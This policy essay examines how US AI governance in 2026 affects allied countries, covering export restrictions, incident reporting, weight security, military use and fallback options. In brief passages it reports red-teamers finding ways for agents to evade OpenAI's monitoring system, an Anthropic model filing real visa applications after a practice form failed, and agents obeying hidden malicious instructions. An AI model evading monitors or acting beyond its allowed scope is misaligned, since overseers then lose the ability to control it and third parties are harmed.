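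On 29 September, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord in which the firms promised to check themselves through internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump calls the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

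The most thorough outside checks of the autumn were also voluntary. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates frontier models, published two in October. In its review of Anthropic's July 2026 risk report, METR agreed that there was little risk of the company's models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several ways for an agent to evade it. OpenAI had also not been monitoring the stage of training in which models practise tasks and keep the behaviour that earns rewards,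 but it now does so for its most capable models.

Both companies deserve credit for opening private systems to critics who then published what they found. But METR could not have stopped either company from releasing a model, and neither company had to give it access.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. Anthropic took both steps without being forced to by a law or an accident. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, presumably because competitors will carry on, so a rule for all developers would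 do more.

Officials object that such a rule would give China the lead, but that depends on the rule. A 30-day test would use up at most about a seventh of a seven-month lead, and probably less, because developers keep working on the next model while testers examine the last one. Incident reports and appeals barely slow research, and better security protects the lead from theft. In the race model, a lead gives developers room to be cautious, so using a small part of it for testing is reasonable. The objection is much stronger against a long pause for American firms alone. It would also be stronger if Chinese companies published equally dangerous open-weight models a few months later, since American tests would then protect the Brazilian bank only for those months, though the bank could repair a lot of software in that time.

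### A published process for restricting models

People in other countries benefit when a government stops a dangerous model, but an official's power to stop any model for any reason harms them. Published criteria for stopping models would let a Japanese power company judge how likely it is to lose a model it plans to buy, and let the Japanese government object if Washington broke its own rules.

The best checklist for such a process is the nine questions that five Democratic senators put to the administration in their letter of 3 August 2026. They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, but none was public by early December. The administration may have replied privately, but that would not help a foreign buyer.

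| The senators asked about | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. The process and standards for judging a model too risky | Nothing: the framework from August is unpublished |
| 2. The legal powers for restricting models | Partial: officials used export controls in June, but have not said when they would do so again |
| 3. The agencies and officials who decide | Partial: several agencies test models, but who has the final say is unclear |
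| 4. A role for independent experts in setting benchmarks | Nothing |
| 5. Notice, rebuttal and appeal for companies | Only the general appeal under export law |
| 6. Criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions | Nothing |
| 7. The legal basis for changes demanded of a developer, and records of them | Nothing: the terms of Anthropic's settlement are unpublished |
| 8. Steps to protect American and allied users and foreign employees | Nothing specific |
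| 9. Whether restrictions drive customers to Chinese models | No published assessment |

The third question is hard to answer. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent received Amazon's warning in June although he does not directly oversee AI testing. A foreign minister seeking an exemption would not have known whom to call. The senators asked only about remedies for companies, but a partner government also needs to know who in Washington must warn it, and how soon.

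Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, has been more forthcoming about the second question, but his answer is not reassuring. He vowed to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. If he means it, a hospital in Norway could lose access to its AI model because of a dispute between an American company and the Pentagon.

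Congress could settle most of the nine questions by statute, but none of the main AI safety bills had become law by early December. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June proposal to make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. A Senate proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions.

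Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The court requirement could help partners, since officials might have failed to persuade a court in June and foreigners would then have kept Fable 5. But it could also leave a dangerous model on sale while lawyers argued about how imminent the danger was, and it is unclear whether the draft would limit export controls at all.

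The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic has admitted that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The override matters abroad because most binding American rules on frontier AI are state laws.

### Incident reports that reach the countries affected

When an AI agent breaks into a foreign computer system, the owner needs to know quickly, because a criminal may find the same way in. The owner's government also needs to know, in case other systems have the same flaw. When nobody has a duty to report, the warning can come far too late, as it did when Australia waited 83 days.

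*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and filed 20 incomplete applications. Anthropic reported this on 8 October. The next day the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that all AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair the damage.

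Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called incident reporting a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement. The task force also has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification. But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The rule of 9 October is therefore not law, though a company would be rash to ignore it because the people behind it are powerful and could retaliate in other ways.

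On 16 October, the day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance that is more useful to a foreign victim. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers cases in which an agent takes significant steps that nobody instructed and breaks its operator's limits, as well as near misses. Its ten practices include notifying the government and coordinating with affected parties. A company that coordinated with affected parties would tell Services Australia directly, without waiting for the US government to do so.

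Officials were still working on a permanent system in November. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes a meeting on 12 November at which Michael discussed national standards for reporting, but no rule followed. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's blog post, says that the task force also urged agencies to limit companies' liability for 12 months. Better sources have not confirmed this. Such a limit could encourage reporting, since Hoefer points out that a candid report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. But American agencies could not waive a company's liability in Australia, so a company might still hesitate to tell the Australian government what it had told the American one. A separate law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats expires on 11 December.

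Companies have few legal duties to disclose dangerous AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal requirement to disclose alarming behaviour that has not yet done concrete harm. Companies listed on the stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, a test that does not directly cover harm to patients. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline. Neither state has to pass these reports on to foreign governments.

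Some companies voluntarily disclose more. In September, OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting AI misbehaviour and disclosed six incidents with it (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). But OpenAI decides what counts as an incident and when to publish it.

Foreign governments have made some rules of their own. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission, wherever the developer is based. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, finds that the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Reporting rules for frontier developers will also miss some incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto experiment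 in which publicly available models powered a worm that adapted as it spread between devices. No company supervises a downloaded model, so only the victims would notice such an incident.

### Security of model weights

Storing models securely in California protects people in Kenya as well as in the United States. Thieves could use a stolen model against people in any country, and its developer could not recall it, just as it could not recall an open-weight model.

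Protecting model weights is also difficult. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND Corporation, 2024) lists 38 ways attackers could get hold of them, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. It defines five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand the best-equipped intelligence agencies.

No federal law sets a minimum level of security for private developers. California requires the largest ones to publish how they protect unreleased weights, which lets outsiders criticise a weak plan but doesn't oblige the company to adopt a strong one. In their October guidance, the three federal agencies advise developers to watch for ways an agent could copy its own weights. The rest is up to the companies. Anthropic, for example, gave security as one reason for delaying its next model.

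The United States has its own reasons to keep model weights from China, so partners, who share that interest, can expect it to try hard. Their interests diverge when American officials cite security as a reason to exclude partners, as they did in September when they asked companies to keep new models from UK AISI. The British testers could not prove themselves trustworthy because nobody had published a security standard for them to meet.

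### Limits on military and surveillance use

The people most likely to face American autonomous weapons or spying live outside the United States. Allied soldiers would fight beside these weapons and could be hit by mistake. Both groups have an interest in rules that keep a responsible person in control of lethal force, and in evidence that the military tests its systems before relying on them.

The Pentagon has prioritised speed in adopting AI. Its AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, called for the newest models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. It required new AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" and argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned models. Congress, however, has pushed for more testing. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires a Pentagon team to develop test procedures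 and security requirements for the models the department buys, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*.

The "any lawful use" rule led to the dispute with Anthropic. The company, which had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept limits beyond the law, and in March 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic (2026) says in its court filing that it received one of the determinations 16 days after the date on the document.

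The courts have split on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found that the first was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and that the government should have heard the company before acting. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports the majority's view that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see Claude as a national security risk. The ruling supports the ban on Claude in the Pentagon and in its contractors' military work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

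The Pentagon argues, fairly, that elected governments should decide how to fight and that a private supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. A partner might even prefer that, since it can negotiate with a government. But the outcome leaves American law as the main limit, and that law is permissive. A Pentagon directive, which any secretary of defence can rewrite, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a senior review of most new autonomous weapons, but does not ban them. In June ABC News (2026) reported that Hegseth would update the directive so that AI systems "respect the chain of command".

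Neither side's position in the dispute protected foreigners from surveillance. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans, and the administration promised to avoid unlawful surveillance. American law protects foreigners living abroad much less than it protects Americans, so a programme that analysed the phone records of every Dane could be consistent with both positions.

International limits are weaker still. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to endorse a voluntary declaration on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, although Washington had supported a similar one in 2024. Trump and Xi's understanding in November that humans should stay involved in military decisions is a welcome exception, but neither government has published rules to implement it.

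### Consultation, and the American score

Washington can hear from affected governments while it still has more than one option, even though it cannot give every partner a vote on its decisions and sometimes has to act within hours. Those governments may know things that American officials do not, such as which hospitals depend on a model.

The Super Intelligence Force is the obvious body for partners to approach first. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it has 120 days from mid-October to advise on how the government should handle AI, so partners have until about mid-February 2027 to make their case. It has promised to engage with developers but has announced no role for foreign governments, and it is meant partly to prevent "overregulation" (AFP, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*). The G7 has discussed a trusted-partner scheme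 and the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration have planned working groups, but neither gives a partner the right to be heard before a decision.

| Requirement | What American law requires | What companies volunteer | US score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | No outside test; California requires published risk assessments | Early access for CAISI, METR's reviews, promised audits | Partial |
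| Published process for restrictions | General export rules, with few published criteria for models | Not in their power | Failed |
| Incident reports abroad | Reports to some states and to investors, none to foreign governments | OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's disclosures | Weak |
| Security of weights | No federal minimum; California requires published plans | Security programmes, Anthropic's delay | Partial |
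| Military and surveillance limits | Lawful use, with a directive on autonomous weapons | Anthropic's two limits, which cost it Pentagon work | Weak |
| Consultation | Public comment on some rules | Testing by UK AISI, some foreign access to Mythos | Weak |

This is a poor result, and Trump is only partly responsible for it. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, a stronger duty than any federal rule imposes today. But it was an executive order, which Trump has since revoked, and the reports went only to the US government. Most partners would struggle to score better. Britain has the best testing institute but no law requiring companies to use it.

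### A design for allied access

One agreement would remedy the failed and weak scores if it set out in advance what partners can have and how Washington may take it away. Pax Silica promises access to "trusted partners" without defining them, so a workable agreement has to start with that definition.

A country would qualify by meeting published criteria, and Washington would have to accept or refuse its application within 90 days, with reasons. The criteria would cover only whether the country can handle powerful models safely:

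- a law against passing on restricted access;
- a minimum security standard for the organisations that receive it;
- a duty on those organisations to check their own users and report incidents;
- an office that answers American warnings at any hour.

A country's taxes, food rules and membership of Chinese-led groups would not affect whether it qualified for access. Kenya could qualify, perhaps by sharing an office with its neighbours, and a NATO member with lax security could fail to. Access would depend on the organisation rather than each user's nationality, so a company that could not check passports would not have to shut everyone out.

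The agreement would then sort models into three levels.

| Level of model | Who could use it | Notice before a new restriction |
|---|---|---|
| General: no stronger than the best open-weight models | Anyone outside embargoed countries | 12 months |
| Frontier: the strongest models on public sale, such as Fable 5 | Anyone in a partner country, on the same terms as Americans | 90 days |
| Restricted: models with dangerous skills and few safeguards, such as Mythos 5 | Vetted operators of critical infrastructure and government testing bodies | 30 days |

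General models get the longest notice before access is cut off because hospitals and tax offices rely on them daily, and because cutting off access protects nobody when an equivalent model is free to download. Classifications would change as open-weight models improve, so a model classed as restricted this year might be classed as general two years later.

In an emergency, an exception is needed so that the commerce secretary could suspend a model at once by certifying in writing that a specific danger required immediate action. Officials would have to call each partner's office the same day and send reasons within 72 hours, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker. The suspension would apply equally to Americans and partners at the same level, and would lapse after 14 days unless the secretary renewed it with new evidence.

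In June 2026, this would still have let Washington suspend both models on the 12th, but partner governments would have heard that evening, and the order would have needed renewing on the 26th. Vetted foreign organisations would also have got Mythos 5 back on the 26th, when American ones did.

Finally, a partner could appeal to a panel of three technical experts with security clearances, one chosen by each side and the third by the other two. The panel would have ten working days to decide. The president could overrule it, but only in writing and with notice to Congress. The proposal has a precedent in the Data Protection Review Court, which Biden created in 2022. This panel of lawyers from outside the government hears Europeans' complaints about American spying, forwarded by their own governments, and can give binding orders to intelligence agencies. Because the court was created by executive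 order, a president could abolish it, but Trump had not done so by September 2025, when an EU court upheld the arrangement.

The United States would give up leverage, since it could no longer threaten to cut off access in a tax dispute. In return, its customers would have less reason to build alternatives, and the organisations that hold its strongest models would be more secure. A president who values the threat more than the customers would refuse the deal.

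### Whether a leading state has ever bound itself

American nuclear trade is a good test of the sceptics' claim that no leading state has ever accepted such limits, because the United States was once almost the only supplier of another dangerous technology that its partners wanted. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it may export reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that have signed a cooperation agreement. The president submits each agreement to Congress, and more than 20 are in force.

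Most of the obligations in American nuclear supply agreements fall on the buyer, who promises to admit inspectors, to ask before passing anything on and not to make weapons with the material, but some bind the United States. Its 2008 agreement with India requires a year's written notice, with reasons, before either side ends it. The United States also promised to help India build up a reserve of fuel against interruptions. If supplies still failed, the two countries would bring together other suppliers, such as France and Russia, to restore them. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to international inspectors, because West Germany and others complained that inspections would burden only their own industries. The offer became a binding agreement in 1980, but it excludes sites important to national security, and inspectors have visited few of the others.

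The objection is historically wrong, but the United States did break a promise. In 1963 it agreed to supply fuel for 30 years to a power station at Tarapur, near Bombay. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress barred fuel exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused to do so, American deliveries stopped, and France took over in 1982. The United States had a serious reason, but it changed the terms with about half of the 30 years left.

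The nuclear record is also relevant to the fear of losing the lead. In 1974 the United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium because its plants were fully booked. Customers turned to European and Soviet suppliers, and the American near-monopoly ended. Doubt about American supply did more to create those competitors than safety restrictions did.

An agreement on AI would be harder to write than one on nuclear fuel, because a reactor runs for decades on a design that hardly changes, while the strongest AI model is replaced within months. A treaty that named models would be out of date before Congress finished reviewing it, so the agreement would have to fix the procedure and leave the list of models to officials. Washington could also offer an equivalent of India's fuel reserve by letting a partner keep a copy of an older model on secure servers in its own country and promising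 not to order it switched off. That copy would keep a health service running through an 18-day suspension. American negotiators accepted limits in nuclear trade because buyers accepted stricter ones, so partners that want notice and appeal should expect to accept security rules in return.

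## Deciding how far to rely on the United States

No such agreement exists, so partners have to plan around a supplier that makes the best models on sale and can withdraw them in an afternoon. One answer for a whole country would be wrong, because a ministry can do without some uses of AI for a month and others hardly for a day. A government can decide use by use, in six steps:

1. List the uses of AI that matter.
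2. Rate the harm of losing each one.
3. Find substitutes.
4. Price the substitutes.
5. Choose a mix.
6. Set signs that would change the choice.

### Listing uses and rating the harm

A register of government AI contracts would miss many important dependencies, because AI is often built into other software. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes a hypothetical Latin American country that runs its power grid, ports and soy supply chain on platforms from foreign cloud companies. A diplomatic or corporate dispute could hold up its ships and food exports. To find such dependencies, officials would have to ask each port and power company which foreign servers its software relies on.

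The harm depends on how long the outage lasts and whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Use | Lost for a day | Lost for a month | Realistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and translating letters | Trivial | Slower offices | Almost any open-weight model |
| Checking tax returns and benefit claims | A small backlog | Some families go unpaid | An older model and extra staff |
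| Reading scans and summarising patient records | Delays | Missed diagnoses | A second model that doctors have already tested |
| Finding flaws in a power grid's software | Trivial, unless an attack is under way | Attackers may find the flaws first | Only a model close to the frontier |

Governments often make the mistake of treating all these uses alike. Banning American models everywhere slows down letter-writing staff with no gain in safety, while allowing them everywhere may leave hospitals without a backup model. After an 18-day gap in access, staff can clear a backlog of tax returns within weeks, but an intruder who entered a power grid during the gap may still be there when access returns.

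### What the substitutes cost

| Option | Cost | Quality | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted American models | Fees for use, with little to build | The best on public sale | The developer and Washington, either of which can end access in minutes |
| American models on domestic servers | A data centre, which an American company may pay for | The same, or slightly older | American updates, licences and chips |
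| Open-weight models as a fallback | Free to download, but servers and testing cost money | A few months behind | Whoever publishes the next version, often a Chinese company |
| National or pooled models | From a few hundred million dollars to about $500 billion | Well behind, except at the top price | American chips, and the other members of the pool |
| Supply-chain leverage | Years of investment in an industry | No model, but possibly better terms for American ones | Continued American need for the product |

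Hosted American models are the natural default. Chatham House argues that aligning with an AI superpower gives a middle power speed, stability and the most advanced technology without the full cost of developing it. But the middle power has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change.

The official American export packages also come with conditions. According to GPPi, a Berlin think tank, in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), at least 51% of the hardware's value should be American and the models should come from companies under American control. Suppliers may not use open-weight models from China. A country that buys a package and also wants a Chinese fallback would therefore have to run the fallback separately.

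Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about middle powers, doubts that paying for American AI will protect customers from losing access to it. In *Cut Off*, he points out that another copy of an office program costs its maker almost nothing, whereas every answer from a frontier model uses scarce chips. Falling prices help less than people hope because they make last year's model cheap, not this year's. He thinks the United States may favour its own firms if chips stay scarce. American advocates have already proposed giving those firms first refusal on American chips.

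In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht separates three risks that governments often confuse: a supplier can raise prices, throttle supply or cut a country off. Governments can deal with price rises through contracts and software that let users switch developers. Buying computing power from data centres in several countries reduces the effect of throttling. To prepare for a cut-off, he recommends secure domestic servers for national security uses and an allied developer such as Mistral as a fallback, even if its models are weaker. Being able to switch between Anthropic and OpenAI would deal with price rises but not with an order from Washington that covered both.

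### American models on domestic servers

American think tanks present local hosting as the answer to worries about sovereignty. *America's AI Exports Program*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington, recommends data centres inside the partner country and confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a chip processes it. It also suggests giving buyers the means to evaluate the models themselves, which would help with sharing safety information.

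These measures help keep patients' records private, but they do not protect access to the model. An American company that operates a data centre in Frankfurt is still subject to orders from Washington, so it is a mistake to call this arrangement independence, as people often do. A copy on machines that the country operates itself, with no internet connection, is more reliable, and Google sells its Gemini models in that form. Such a copy could keep working through a short suspension, but it would still need a licence and updates from the developer. A government that ignored an American order to delete it would invite a much larger dispute.

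Local hosting can also make a system more fragile. CNAS (2026) cites a March 2021 fire that destroyed a Strasbourg data centre owned by the French company OVH, along with the data of thousands of customers who had no copy elsewhere. More recently, Iranian strikes on the UAE took down two of Amazon's three data centres in the region and disrupted banks and payments. Amazon normally offers backup across borders, but Emirati rules on keeping data in the country limited it. CNAS recommends local hosting only for the most sensitive work.

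In an interview recorded with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, on 19 June 2026, Leicht proposed that a country help an American developer build a data centre with about a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years. In return, the developer would guarantee the country the same commercial access to its models as American customers get. He prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government because Washington can reopen its deals over unrelated matters, as it did with Britain over food standards. If the company broke its promise, the host country could cut the data centre's electricity. If Washington ordered the company to cut off the country's access, the company would have a reason to lobby against the order.

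His interviewer objected that companies may be powerless when security officials are alarmed. Leicht replied that access had stayed equal during the June suspension, since Americans had lost Fable 5 too. But later in June, Washington restored Mythos 5 to American organisations before foreign ones. Leicht had already conceded that access to restricted models would require shared security standards as well as data centres. A deal of this kind is therefore worth more to a country's banks and software firms than to the people who defend its power grid.

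### Open-weight models as a fallback

An open-weight fallback is cheap because the developer has already paid to train it. Brookings notes that near-frontier Chinese models cost so little to obtain that they weaken the commercial case for building another general-purpose model. Some open-weight models are small enough for poor countries to run. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model, to run on a single high-end chip, though one chip serves only a limited number of people at a time.

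A Chinese fallback carries risks that partners often ignore when they see it only as protection from Washington. A downloaded Chinese model, unlike a Chinese hosted service, does not need to send data to China, but it can still behave badly. In September 2025 CAISI reported that AI agents using DeepSeek's models were far more likely than agents using American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. CAISI's job includes finding fault with Chinese models, but a partner can repeat the test. Dependence can also grow beyond the model. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, says that China often supplies the infrastructure too, cheaply or free. She fears a "Huawei model on steroids", in which countries end up with systems that do not work with American ones.

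Leicht adds that Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models once other countries depend on them. The safest fallback therefore includes at least two open-weight models from different countries. Staff should test them on real work and practise switching to them, because a hospital that waits until a cut-off to check a model for clinical errors will have no fallback for the first weeks.

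### National and pooled models

Leicht estimates that building a model to match the best American ones would cost about $500 billion over four years. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together may spend more than that in 2026 alone. Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford it together, he told 80,000 Hours, but he knows of no treasury that would agree. The project would have no clear business case. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of the interview, compares it to a warplane, which a country buys without expecting to make money. The United States could also press the participating countries to stop, and the summary lists tariffs, an end to intelligence sharing and a block on Nvidia chips among the likely American responses.

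A cheaper project could aim to stay a few months behind the leaders, but Leicht sees a problem with both ways of doing this. If the project does its own research, it costs nearly as much as a frontier developer and has no advantage to sell. If it copies what the leaders release, it depends on continued access to their models, which the country doubted in the first place. He also worries that governments protect such projects after they fall behind. As an example, he describes French officials who start meetings by struggling with a domestic video-call program, then give up and use the telephone.

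Brookings proposes a middle course between building a national model and relying entirely on imports. Under this plan, which it calls "modular sovereignty", Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the expensive parts, such as large training runs and testing, and each would build its own applications. They would concentrate on AI that controls physical systems such as railways, water supplies and hospital equipment. American platforms are less established in this field, and a security agency may reject a Chinese controller however cheap it is. The partners could not compete on cost, because China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

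The plan relies on public purchasing more than on subsidies. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, compared with the €10 billion of public money on offer for AI data centres. Firm orders would let suppliers borrow and invest, as early airline orders did for Airbus. Gaia-X, a European cloud project with little capital and no one responsible for a product, never produced a rival to the American companies.

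Brookings acknowledges that the plan would need several hundred billion dollars, far more than the tens of billions that existing funds could plausibly supply. The plan would also come too late for a country that expects a cut-off in 2027, which would need something else in the meantime. Japan's Noetra expects its first major model around fiscal year 2028 and its robotics model around 2030, and the first European data centres should open in mid-2028. Gideon Rachman is more pessimistic about the wider effort. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), he argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

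### Leverage

A country has leverage when cutting it off would hurt the United States, even if the country doesn't supply chips. Leicht suggests that AI companies will need factories, drug trials and robots to turn their models' ideas into products, and that Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at these. Forethought, a research organisation, adds that a country can gain leverage by using frontier AI heavily, so that developers earn more from it, and by buying shares in the companies once they list on the stock market.

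Heavy use is the weaker of these. It raises the country's own losses in a cut-off as well as the developer's, and the order in June came from the government, not from a company worried about sales. Owning shares in a developer also gives little protection, since a shareholder in Anthropic could not have stopped the order.

The sharper disagreement is about threats. Leicht's interview summary says that a coalition building its own frontier model would have to threaten to withhold inputs such as ASML's machines. Brookings thinks such threats would provoke the confrontation that partners should avoid, and prefers making mutual dependence visible so that it encourages restraint. Brookings has the better case for most partners, because withholding inputs would take effect much more slowly than a US cut-off. A threat makes more sense as a response to a long cut-off than as a first step.

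### The four scenarios

The value of each option depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) build four scenarios from the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. The table shows which scenario name presumably goes with each combination.

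| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Chokepoint World is the most dangerous scenario for partners. In it, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and its officials have a reason and the means to restrict the best models. Countries with something the United States needs can bargain for access, and the rest go without. An open-weight fallback would be worth much less than it is today.

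If the gap stays small, the fallback is nearly as good as the American model, so American restrictions do little harm. Differences between countries then depend on how well their firms and ministries use AI, especially when progress is fast and slow adopters have little time to catch up. If the gap is large but progress is slow, a country loses less by waiting for a restricted model, because the model it already has takes longer to become outdated.

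The evidence for late 2026 is mixed. Open-weight models trail by about four months on average, which suggests a small gap, but withheld models such as Mythos 5.1 may make it wider. Carnegie advises favouring choices that help in most of the four worlds. Positions in the supply chain help in almost all of them, and most in the worst, but take a long time to build. Carnegie cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that succeeded.

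### The argument over digital sovereignty

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that many governments are preparing for the wrong danger. He criticizes the idea, which he attributes to the United Nations, that every country should own a minimum of computers, data and models. He argues that nations, like companies, enter a crowded market and earn almost nothing when they copy an existing product. If forty governments each build a national model, he says, they will achieve "synchronized mediocrity" while American firms move on. He wants countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty", the ability to create something new, and to draw on trusted partners for the rest.

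His example is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. The United States had no national maker of base stations, so it bought them from allies and built cloud services and AI on top of the networks.

Helberg is right about the waste. Leicht agrees that middle powers should not try to build frontier models, and Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from India and the UAE that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most nations. But Helberg's argument about profit does not address the partners' worry about supply, and the 5G comparison is weak on this point. American operators could choose among Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung, whose home countries could not coerce Washington, and a base station can carry calls without its maker's permission. Where the United States did see a dangerous dependence, on Taiwanese chip factories, Congress provided $39 billion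 in 2022 to subsidise factories at home, even though the Taiwanese ones were better and cheaper.

The timing also hurt him. According to Axios, he made the criticism while the suspension was in force, in the same week of June that 35 countries signed the AI opportunity statement. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* describes distrust of American companies and the American government as a leading reason for the sovereignty movement even before the suspension strengthened it.

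Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also starts from American interests but stresses exports. In *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that the United States supplies the world's advanced compute and should sell it widely, though not to China. That would suit most partners, because chips they have already received are harder to withdraw than access to hosted models. The condition about China can cause problems for partners, as it did for data centre operators in Malaysia and Singapore in November.

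Joshi, Leicht and Brookings all reject both complete independence and complete dependence on one superpower. Leicht would spend money on access to the best general models, because he expects small differences in quality to decide competition between firms and between attackers and defenders. Brookings would instead spend it on control of the systems that run factories and hospitals. A country with strong industry can do both if its budget allows.

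### A worked example

The country and figures in this example are invented. The country gains €40 million a day from American models, and its analysts see a 30% chance each year of an 18-day cut-off. A cut-off would cost 18 × €40 million, or €720 million. Multiplying by 30% gives an expected loss of €216 million a year, the average annual loss over the very long run.

Suppose a fallback keeps 70% of the value. The country then loses €12 million a day during a cut-off, and its expected loss falls to 0.3 × 18 × €12 million, or €64.8 million. The fallback saves an expected €151.2 million a year, so it is worth buying for €100 million.

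The fallback saves €504 million in each 18-day cut-off (18 × €28 million). At a cost of €100 million a year, it pays for itself if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above about 20%. The analysts therefore only need to judge whether the chance is above 20%, not whether it is 30% or 45%.

Now take a rarer and longer cut-off, with a 5% yearly chance of lasting 180 days.

| | 30% chance of 18 days | 5% chance of 180 days |
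|---|---|---|
| Loss in one cut-off, no fallback | €720 million | €7.2 billion |
| Expected yearly loss, no fallback | €216 million | €360 million |
| Expected yearly loss, with fallback | €64.8 million | €108 million |
| Yearly saving from the fallback | €151.2 million | €252 million |
| Chance at which a €100 million fallback pays | about 20% | about 2% |

The long cut-off is one-sixth as likely as the short one, but its expected damage is greater, and it justifies the fallback even if the analysts have overestimated its chance by half. A plan that considers only a repeat of June would leave out most of the expected damage.

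These averages hide large differences between years and between tasks. In 19 years out of 20 there is no long cut-off, the country loses nothing, and a finance minister can call the €100 million a waste. In the remaining year the country loses €7.2 billion, and some companies may go bankrupt. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such cut-off is about 40%. The 70% is also an average, so it could mean that the fallback does nearly all the letter-writing and none of the cyber defence.

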